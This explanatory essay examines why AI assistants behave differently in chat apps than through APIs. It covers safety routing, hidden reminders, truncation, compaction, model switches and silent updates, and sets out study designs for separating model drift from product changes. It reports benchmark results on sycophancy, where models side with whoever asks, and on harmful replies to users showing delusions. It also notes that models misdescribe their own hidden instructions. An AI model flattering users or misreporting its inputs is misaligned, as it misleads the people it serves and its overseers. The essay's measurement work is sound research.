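Routing is a plausible explanation for GPT-4o. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that some sensitive conversations would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that tests had started and explained that the router decides message by message and that each switch is temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). From October 3, OpenAI sent sensitive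 parts of chats with non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Some of the "GPT-4o" replies in the app may therefore have come from GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the router was active for GPT-4o through the API.

The results by subject fit this explanation. In the app, GPT-4o's helpful behaviour outweighed its harmful behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. A router that detects acute distress should catch more of the conversations about mania or psychosis. Routing would also explain why GPT-5 had a smaller gap, since redirecting a GPT-5 Instant chat to GPT-5 Instant would not change the model.

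However, a system prompt with instructions about mental health could produce the same pattern. Routing also doesn't fit the timing well, because an increasingly delusional user should have triggered the router more often and widened the gap. The router may have stopped triggering once the distress had turned into a shared story. According to Turley, ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask, so testers could check, although their question would become part of the conversation.

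Truncation is less likely. Twenty exchanges as long as those in the memoir example total 12,000 tokens, well under the fast model's window on the Plus plan in June 2026. Truncation is still possible, because the limit may have been different in autumn 2025 and replies on these subjects can be long. A hidden reminder could have been inserted at any turn.

### Single questions in fresh chats

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested models without a long conversation. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested compaction.) Between March and May 2026, they compared seven systems: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. Each system answered the questions from nine benchmarks five times in the app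 and five times through the API.

One of the benchmarks, AITA, measures sycophancy with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each post has a flipped version in which the poster is at fault. A model fails if it sides with the poster in both versions, because it is then agreeing with whoever asks.

| Benchmark | Subject | API | App | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
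| ARC | Science questions | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday scenes | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| WinoGrande | What a word refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
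| AITA | Sycophancy | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |

Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better overall through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Repeated runs also agreed more often through the API, 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8% in the app.

The sycophancy test matters most for claims about an assistant's character, and it has by far the largest gap. Without it, the average gap would be about 2.4 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the sycophancy pairs through the API but only 44.2% in the app. Users could therefore find the app more agreeable than published API tests suggest, even in the first reply.

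Wang and colleagues opened a new chat for every question, so reminders triggered by length, truncation and compaction can't explain the gap they found. A reminder triggered by content could still have contributed, because a question about race might conceivably set off the Claude app's ethics_reminder in the first message. The system prompt, hidden settings and differences in the model itself also remain possible causes.

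According to one appendix, however, the earlier questions in the bias test were still in the conversation when later ones were asked. The discrepancy probably makes little difference to the results. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a separate chat for each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1%, close to the 84.0% in their main app runs and still well below its 88.8% through the API. GPT-5.3 Instant also gave nearly the same result both ways.

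### Controls for routing, personalisation and timing

To limit differences in routing, Wang and colleagues sent all requests from one network, used one subscription plan per provider, and rotated the runs across several new accounts. They also ran the bias test from three accounts for each of four systems. The accounts' scores didn't differ significantly, although ChatGPT's ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%. These checks can't rule out every kind of routing, since a company may test a different model on some requests without any visible sign.

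To prevent personalisation, the researchers turned off memory and chat history and gave each run a new browser profile with no cookies from earlier sessions. Their software waited until every session had a fresh chat and the right model selected, then submitted the question to the apps and the APIs within seconds of each other, so a company's update between two days of testing should have affected both the app and API results. The hour and the day of the week explained almost none of the variation in the answers.

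They also turned off web search and other tools where they could, and asked Gemini not to search in either condition. The software typed the questions instead of pasting them because one app turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, evidently changing the form of the message before the model received it.

Even with these precautions, the comparison has a large gap because the companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the app. Wang and colleagues had to match each app to the closest model listed in the API documentation. If the versions differed, part of the 3.4 points comes from differences between the models and not from the text around them.

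### Adding the app's system prompt to the API

The app has a system prompt and a plain API request doesn't, so Wang and colleagues repeated the API tests on five systems with publicly circulated copies of the system prompts. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but it barely changed the gap between their scores. The paper reports an average gap size of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Averaging the 45 results in its appendix gives smaller figures, 3.8 and 4.2, which lead to the same conclusion.

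The averages make the prompts look unimportant, but they had large effects on sycophancy. The table shows how often each system passed that test.

| System | API alone | API with a public system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
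| Gemini 3 Flash, fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

With a copy of the app's system prompt, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored nearly the same through the API as in the app. Gemini became considerably more sycophantic than in its app, and Opus 4.6's score moved away from its app's score. Operator text can clearly change how readily a model agrees with people, but the copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap between the app and the API the real ones would explain.

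Changing the settings available through the API helped even less. Wang and colleagues varied two settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and found no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight tests. Varying the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight. Less reasoning in the app also doesn't seem to explain the largest gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was on WinoGrande. It scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app, but GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off still scored 85% through the API.

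### Gaps that go in both directions

Neither audit supports a general rule that apps make models behave better or worse. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-5.3 Instant with single questions. With web search off, the model was 2 to 3 points less accurate in the app than through the API on both benchmarks. With search on, it was more accurate in the app on one of them. Phrasing also differed between the app and the API, and when the model refused a question in one setting, it often answered it in another.

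Encarnación and colleagues also used the bias test that Wang and colleagues had used, but in Wang's study GPT-5.3 Instant scored higher in the app (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%). Both groups used the same model name in the API. Encarnación's group used ChatGPT without logging in, whereas Wang's had Enterprise accounts, and the two groups also used different samples of questions and tested on different dates. A difference between the app and the API may therefore not hold for other kinds of users, even with the same model and benchmark.

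Personality tests can also give different results. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models on psychological questionnaires and found lower hostility through the API than in the apps.

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100, starting a new chat for each run on the web. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times on the web but gave a rating of 25 every time through the API. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro rated the claim 36 on the web and 15 through the API. Grok 4.1 Fast gave an average rating of 75 through the API but a rating of 0 in 13 of 15 runs on the web.

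### When the name stays the same but the model changes

The Grok result had been different three months earlier, when the same model averaged 75 through the API and 72 on the web. Comparisons between apps and APIs, or between repeated tests of the same API, can therefore go out of date quickly.

Kirgis and colleagues found that replies from gpt-5-chat-latest, the API endpoint they used for ChatGPT-5, changed between mid-August and early October 2025. An endpoint is the address or name a program uses to reach a particular model. The team compared its own October tests with August results on the same 14 openings from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark it had adapted. GPT-5 graded both sets. In August, the replies showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor, though the human graders put the ratio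 at only 2.6 to 1. GPT-4o's endpoint scored about the same both times, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the difference.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the "latest" endpoint points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using, so a model update may explain the reversal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the versions from August 15 and October 3 on deliberately difficult conversations. Scores for safe replies rose from 0.273 to 0.926 for users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The document doesn't mention the API endpoint, but the dates and the direction of the change fit the reversal closely.

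OpenAI announced this update in its notes for ChatGPT, but a researcher who saved only the endpoint's name would have had no record of it. The gradual release could also explain some of the GPT-5 gap in the app. If the endpoint switched to the new version before the testers' accounts did, the app would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to its hidden text.

The later audit has a similar problem. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026, between two groups of tests that Wang and colleagues ran on it. The API scored higher on all five benchmarks run before the update, by 1.2 to 8.7 points, but the app scored higher on three of the four run in May. The questions were different, so the update may not have caused the reversal, but the average for this system probably combines results from at least two versions of the model.

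The app can also change while the API stays the same. In late October 2025, Scarso and colleagues asked Grok 4 on the web to rate the ethnonationalist claim and got ratings from 10 to 92. Two weeks later the ratings were stable at 70 to 75, while the API average stayed at about 25. They attribute the change to an undocumented update. The new ratings were close to the 70 that a different model, Grok 4 Fast, gave through the API later that month, so the website may have switched models.

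A model's settings can change while its name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because users preferred faster answers. It also reduced the "Extended" setting by mistake and restored it on February 4.

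## Telling the model's behaviour from the product's

For over three weeks, that mistake gave ChatGPT users on the Extended setting less reasoning than they had chosen. A user who noticed hastier answers couldn't have told from the chat whether the cause was the setting, the model or the length of the conversation. Researchers who study long chats have the same problem. The longer a hosted chat gets, the more likely it is that the operator has added a reminder, cut old turns or replaced them with a summary, so researchers can't tell from the replies alone why later ones differ from earlier ones.

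### Why the turn number doesn't identify a cause

Suppose a researcher rates the warmth of an assistant's replies in many chats, none of which starts with a reminder. Let h(n) be the change that n turns of history would cause with everything else held fixed, p(n) the share of chats with a reminder in the input at turn n, and r the reminder's average effect. If the effects simply add up, the average change since the first turn is

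C(n) = h(n) + p(n) × r

The researcher observes only C. If history has no effect, but 80% of chats contain a reminder by turn 60 and the reminder lowers warmth by 2.5 points, average warmth falls by 2.0 points. It falls by the same amount if there are no reminders and the history lowers warmth by 2.0 points. Collecting more chats would make the estimate of C more precise but wouldn't help the researcher choose between these explanations.

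Statistical adjustment can't solve this if the operator's rule depends strictly on length. If every chat gets the reminder at turn 30, there are no 40-turn chats without it to compare against. An inserted instruction should act at once and drift is supposed to be gradual, so the shape of the change offers a hint. But Ding and colleagues found that one model's manner changed after a single step of coding, and abrupt changes at different turns look gradual when averaged across chats.

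A score that stays the same throughout a conversation is ambiguous too. Suppose an assistant's flattery would rise from 3 to 6 on a ten-point scale over 60 turns, but a reminder lowers it by 3. The score ends where it began, and the researcher reports that the model doesn't become more flattering. A developer who uses the same model without the reminder would get the full increase.

| Change in the product | What it can imitate | What it can hide |
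|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Sudden coldness | Growing flattery, or a fading persona |
| Truncation | Forgetfulness, or a return to the default manner | Drift caused by the dropped turns |
| Compaction | Sudden blandness, or disregard for the user's rules | Drift sustained by the style of earlier replies |
| Switch to another model | A sudden change of ability or personality | Drift in the model that answered before |

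### A two-by-two example

The solution is to vary the history and the reminder independently. Suppose a researcher who controls the whole input rates warmth from 0 to 10 in four kinds of chat, with these invented averages:

| | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Long chat | 7.5 | 5.0 |

In these four results, the long history lowers warmth by 0.5 points, with or without the reminder, and the reminder lowers it by another 2.5. In an app that sends the reminder only in long chats, the researcher would see just two of the results, the short chat without the reminder and the long chat with it, and could wrongly attribute the whole 3.0-point drop to the length of the chat.

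This split works only because the two effects add up. Suppose instead that the long chat with the reminder scores 4.0 and the other averages stay the same, so the total fall is 4.0 points. If the researcher counts the history first, it accounts for 0.5 points and the reminder for 3.5. Counting the reminder first gives 2.5 points for the reminder and 1.5 for the history. One point of the fall occurs only when both are present, which statisticians call an interaction:

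(4.0 − 5.5) − (7.5 − 8.0) = −1.0

That point can't be attributed to either cause from the data. Splitting it equally would be a convention, so reporting all four averages is more informative.

Inserted text and the conversation around it seem likely to interact in long chats. A reminder to look for signs of delusion is barely relevant in a short chat about recipes, but much more relevant after fifty turns about a cosmic theory. In the tests of Paul, the Discord agent, leaving out the persona text caused failures after an automated heartbeat but none after a conversation rich in Paul's character.

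Detecting an interaction takes many chats. If scores vary from chat to chat with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interaction's standard error is 0.6 points with 25 chats of each kind, so a study could easily miss a true interaction of 1.0 point. With 100 of each kind, the standard error is 0.3 points.

### Replaying a recorded conversation

Researchers can produce all four kinds of chat by saving a conversation and sending copies of it through the API, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions. They can add the reminder to one copy, leave it out of another, and sample many replies from each.

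For a chat app, however, an outsider usually has only the visible transcript. Replaying it through the API shows how the model responds to the history alone, assuming the API offers the same model. The difference from the app's reply is then the combined effect of everything the app adds, removes or changes, and the outsider can't tell which part is responsible.

The model's earlier reasoning makes an exact replay harder. On Anthropic's newest models, deleting a reminder invalidates the reasoning that came after it, and the API then either rejects the request or drops that reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. If the API drops it, the copy lacks both the reminder and the later reasoning.

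Sharing the conversation with another team causes further losses. Reasoning from several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. In any other account, the API drops it without an error, but lists the dropped blocks so researchers can check. A team that removes personal details before publishing a conversation also has to remove all the reasoning that comes after the first of those details. Removing earlier reasoning from every copy probably gives the fairest comparison, although the copies will then be less like the original chat.

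A replay also fixes the user's side of the conversation, so it measures only the reminder's immediate effect. In a real chat, a cold reply at turn 30 may make the user curt at turn 31, and the assistant may then respond to the curtness. To measure these later effects, the researcher has to let a person or a simulated user continue from each copy, and the conversations will soon differ in other ways too.

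Some comparisons can't be repeated. Kirgis and colleagues found much more harmful behaviour through the API than in the ChatGPT app. Nobody can now rerun the app half of their study, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though it didn't change the API at that time.

### Separating turns from tokens

A long chat can have many turns, many tokens or both. Truncation and compaction usually depend on the number of tokens. A reminder might depend on the number of messages, and the influence of earlier replies on the assistant's style may depend on how many there are.

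To separate the effect of turn count from that of total length, a researcher could compare chats of 10 and 40 turns, each at totals of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. If warmth falls in both kinds of 40-turn chat, the number of turns is the likelier cause. If it falls in both kinds of 32,000-token chat, total length is the likelier cause. The limitation is that the average message length must also vary, from 200 to 3,200 tokens, and people may chat more warmly in short messages than in long ones.

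Ding and colleagues matched the filler to the real session in both length and number of turns, so we can't tell from their study whether the length or the number of turns lowered the scores relative to an empty context.

If the model's behaviour changes suddenly at about the same number of tokens in many unrelated chats in the app, a product rule is the likely cause, because a history about divorce and one about tax returns are unlikely to affect the model at the same point. The researcher would have to estimate the number of tokens, since it includes hidden text.

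### Placebo reminders

A placebo reminder shows how much of a reminder's effect comes from its content. It has the same length, position and role label as the real one but covers something irrelevant, such as how to write dates. If the real reminder lowers warmth by 2.5 points and the placebo lowers it by 1.0, the remaining 1.5 points are due to the real reminder's content.

No text is neutral, however. Five hundred words of dry rules about dates might make an assistant more formal. In Ding and colleagues' tests, three placebos with the same structure had noticeably different effects, so a study should use several placebos. The study could also test the reminder's passages separately. If the passage on emojis lowers warmth as much as the whole reminder does, the passage on mental health probably isn't the cause.

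These tests need an API that accepts system messages. A user who pastes a placebo into the Claude app adds it to a message that already has hidden text around it, and the system prompt includes an instruction for Claude to be wary of tagged text in the user's turn.

### Planting facts to find missing turns

An outsider can test for missing turns by planting facts that the model couldn't guess. A user might mention at turn 1 that a neighbour's boat is called Tern 47, at turn 5 that a cousin's locker number is 318, and so on, then ask about all of them at turn 40. If the assistant gives every fact from turn 12 onwards correctly and none from before, the app has probably dropped the earlier turns. Scattered gaps would suggest that the app replaced the earlier turns with a summary.

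The test needs a baseline, because a model can fail to recall text that is still in its input. Suppose the model recalls 95% of such facts when the researcher sends the full history through the API. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing three particular facts is about 1 in 8,000, so three missing facts in the app would be strong evidence that the text was no longer in the model's input. The misses may not be independent, though, since models often recall one region of a long input worse than another.

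Correct answers are harder to interpret. The model may have received the full history, a summary that happened to include the facts, or a passage that the app retrieved after the question. The facts could also survive when an instruction from the same turn doesn't, so a separate test should check whether the model still follows the instruction. Asking about the facts puts them back into the conversation, which makes the chat less useful for later tests. Planted facts can reveal only missing text, not an inserted reminder.

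### Asking the model what it received

Asking a model whether it has received a reminder gives weak evidence, because the model generates its answer like any other text and can plausibly describe an instruction it never received. Copies of Anthropic's reminders circulate online, so a model may have learned their wording in training. Asking "What does your hidden reminder say?" also presumes that there is one.

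A model's denial that it received a reminder is no more reliable. The operator may have told the model not to discuss its instructions, or the reminder may have changed an earlier reply and then expired. The model's private reasoning might mention a reminder, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block requests to repeat that reasoning word for word. Users can still ask "why did you do that?", but the explanation they get isn't a record of the model's reasoning.

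Researchers can measure how reliable such reports are by inserting a reminder into half of a set of API chats and asking about it in all of them. Suppose the model reports a reminder in 90% of the chats that have one and 20% of those that don't. If 30% of similar chats in the app contain a reminder, a report of one would be right about 66% of the time:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

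This is better than nothing, but the 30% is usually unknown, and the app's system prompt may change how the model answers.

Some reports are easier to check. Repeating the question in fresh chats shows whether the wording stays the same, which was the test suggested for Gemini's supposed hidden message, and a published text can confirm a quotation. Hidden instructions can also show up in an assistant's replies. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a sample reply to a parent who wants a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner, in which Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the parent's request to the app, he got almost the same sentences back, including the offer of an axolotl.

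That is much better evidence than Claude's description of its own input, because a model is very unlikely to produce the same axolotl by chance. Researchers could rule out the remaining possibility, that the model learned the reply in training, by sending the request through the API without the system prompt. For an unpublished reminder, they could look for similar traces, such as a distinctive phrase that appears only in long chats.

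### When another model takes over

A chat's behaviour can also change because a different model is answering. Anthropic runs safety checks on every request to its Fable models and to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When a check flags a request, the app usually sends it to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests and Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. The app shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it.

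These switches become more common as a chat grows. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The weaker model then stays selected until the user switches back. Anthropic warns that the same request may trigger another switch after that if it is still in the conversation.

If each message had a 0.5% chance of switching the chat to a weaker model, and nobody switched back, the weaker model would be answering in about 18% of chats by turn 40. If its replies scored 2 points lower for warmth, average warmth would have fallen by almost 0.4 points, although neither model had changed. A switch also changes the context, because Anthropic withholds the refusing model's reasoning from its replacement.

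Researchers can manage this confound if they record the notice and label. A transcript copied as plain text may lose the labels. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the chat. On the API, switching happens only if the developer has set it up, and Anthropic marks the responses so the developer can tell when it has happened.

ChatGPT's safety router switches models for one message at a time, so a switch should show up as an isolated reply in a different style. The Decoder reported in 2025 that ChatGPT didn't notify users of these switches.

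ChatGPT can also change models when a user reaches a usage limit or when OpenAI retires a model. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paid users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. People in long chats are more likely to reach a limit, so this switch would tend to come late in a conversation. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models that month, existing chats continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. Someone who returned to an old chat was then talking to a new model that had received the old model's replies as its own.

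Tone can also change without a new model name. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its personality more conversational. On February 10, it updated the model to be "more measured and grounded in tone". A user who kept one chat going through both dates might have found the assistant friendlier and then more reserved, for reasons unrelated to the chat.

The model label may be unreliable. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, ChatGPT users complained in August 2026 that a smaller model was answering instead of the one they had selected. One reported that the label still read GPT-5.6 Sol while a data field listed gpt-5.5-mini. An apparent OpenAI representative closed the thread by explaining that account activity can temporarily limit access to models, but did not confirm that the label was wrong.

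### Hidden changes without a switch

The hardest case to detect came from Anthropic. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less effective at certain tasks in frontier AI development without telling the user. The passage of its system card quoted by Willison (2026) lists three possible methods, none of which involves switching to another model. Anthropic could modify the prompt, use steering vectors (numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of weights to change a model's behaviour).

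Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and Anthropic soon apologized and decided to make the safeguards visible. Such a rare measure can't explain most complaints about long chats. But it shows that even a complete record of the model's input may not be enough to tell the model's behaviour from the product's, because steering or fine-tuning could make a model with the same name respond differently to the same text.

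### Logs and research access

Only the provider can answer some of these questions. Wang and colleagues divided the path from question to answer into nine layers and couldn't observe two of them at all: the exact model version and how the company's servers handled each request.

A provider could answer most of the remaining questions with a short log for each reply. The log would include the exact model version, the system prompt's version, the type and position of any inserted text, the number of tokens dropped, and any summary used, including summaries that developers now get only in encrypted form. If the wording of a security warning had to stay secret, the provider could replace it with a code.

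An app account with separate switches for reminders, truncation and compaction would be even more useful than a log. Researchers could switch a reminder off to test whether it caused the model's coldness, which they can't establish from a log showing that the two appeared together.

Logs of real chats contain private material, so researchers would need to get the users' consent or use artificial conversations. The provider would also choose what to share. Wang and colleagues point to audits of social media platforms, which found that the data companies gave researchers may not match what users saw. Independent tests of the app would therefore still be necessary.

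Automating those tests in the app may breach the company's terms, and testing can change the product's behaviour. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* warns that suspicious activity, such as access from unknown locations, may lead to a temporary downgrade. A group of new accounts sending scripted questions could look suspicious, and the researchers might then be measuring a downgrade that their own tests triggered.

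### The case for studying the whole product

These distinctions matter little to a person whose assistant has just wrongly told them that they sound unwell, because the reply came from the product as a whole. A regulator or a worried parent needs to assess the product with its reminders, summaries and routing in place. Testing the model alone could mislead them, as the API results for GPT-4o would have done.

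A model's response to a reminder also depends on the model itself. The same 500 words might make one model slightly more careful and another hostile because the two were trained differently. For example, the rules that Robinette and colleagues repeated helped one Gemma model far more than a smaller one. A model that overreacts to a mild instruction has a fault, even if users would never have noticed it without that instruction.

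These arguments are good reasons to test products first when the question is harm. They support the claim that an app becomes cold in long chats, or that a model overreacts to a particular text, but not that long conversations wear away a model's character. The distinction affects the remedy, because an operator can rewrite a reminder in an afternoon, while drift caused by the conversation history may require new training. It also affects who should worry, since developers who use the model through the API would get the drift but not the app's reminder.

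### What a careful paper should report

A paper on persona drift in long chats should give readers enough information to judge which explanations remain open:

- The access path, meaning the app or the API, with the subscription plan, the account settings and the date of every conversation.
- The exact model name, any label or notice of a switch, and whether automatic switching was on.
- The full effective context where the researchers controlled it, including the system prompt and tools. Otherwise, the paper should list the parts they couldn't see.
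- Length in both turns and tokens, with a definition of a turn. The main session in Ding and colleagues' study had 1,242 user turns but 9,643 steps.
- The rule for cutting or summarizing the history, the summaries themselves, and whether the model received its earlier reasoning.
- Who wrote the earlier assistant replies, since a model may copy another model's style.
- The baseline, the placebos, and the number of chats and repeated replies in each condition.
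- Results for individual chats as well as averages, so that readers can tell a sudden change from a gradual one.
- How the researchers treated refusals and unusable replies.

How researchers score unusable replies can change a study's result. Ding and colleagues tested how accurately three models continued a coding task by calling a tool. All three did significantly better after a Claude session than after an unrelated GPT session. When the researchers scored missing and unreadable calls as zero, the improvement remained significant for only one model.

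Papers that rank models also need to say whether they used the app or the API. Wang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.52 between seven systems' app and API rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. On one language test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but narrowly lost to it in the app.

The conclusion should be no broader than the test. A researcher who has only app transcripts could report that, in the Claude app on a paid plan in November 2026, replies after turn 40 were less warm than replies before turn 10. To report that Claude itself becomes less warm as conversations get longer, the researcher would need to compare long and short chats in which the rest of the input was known and identical.
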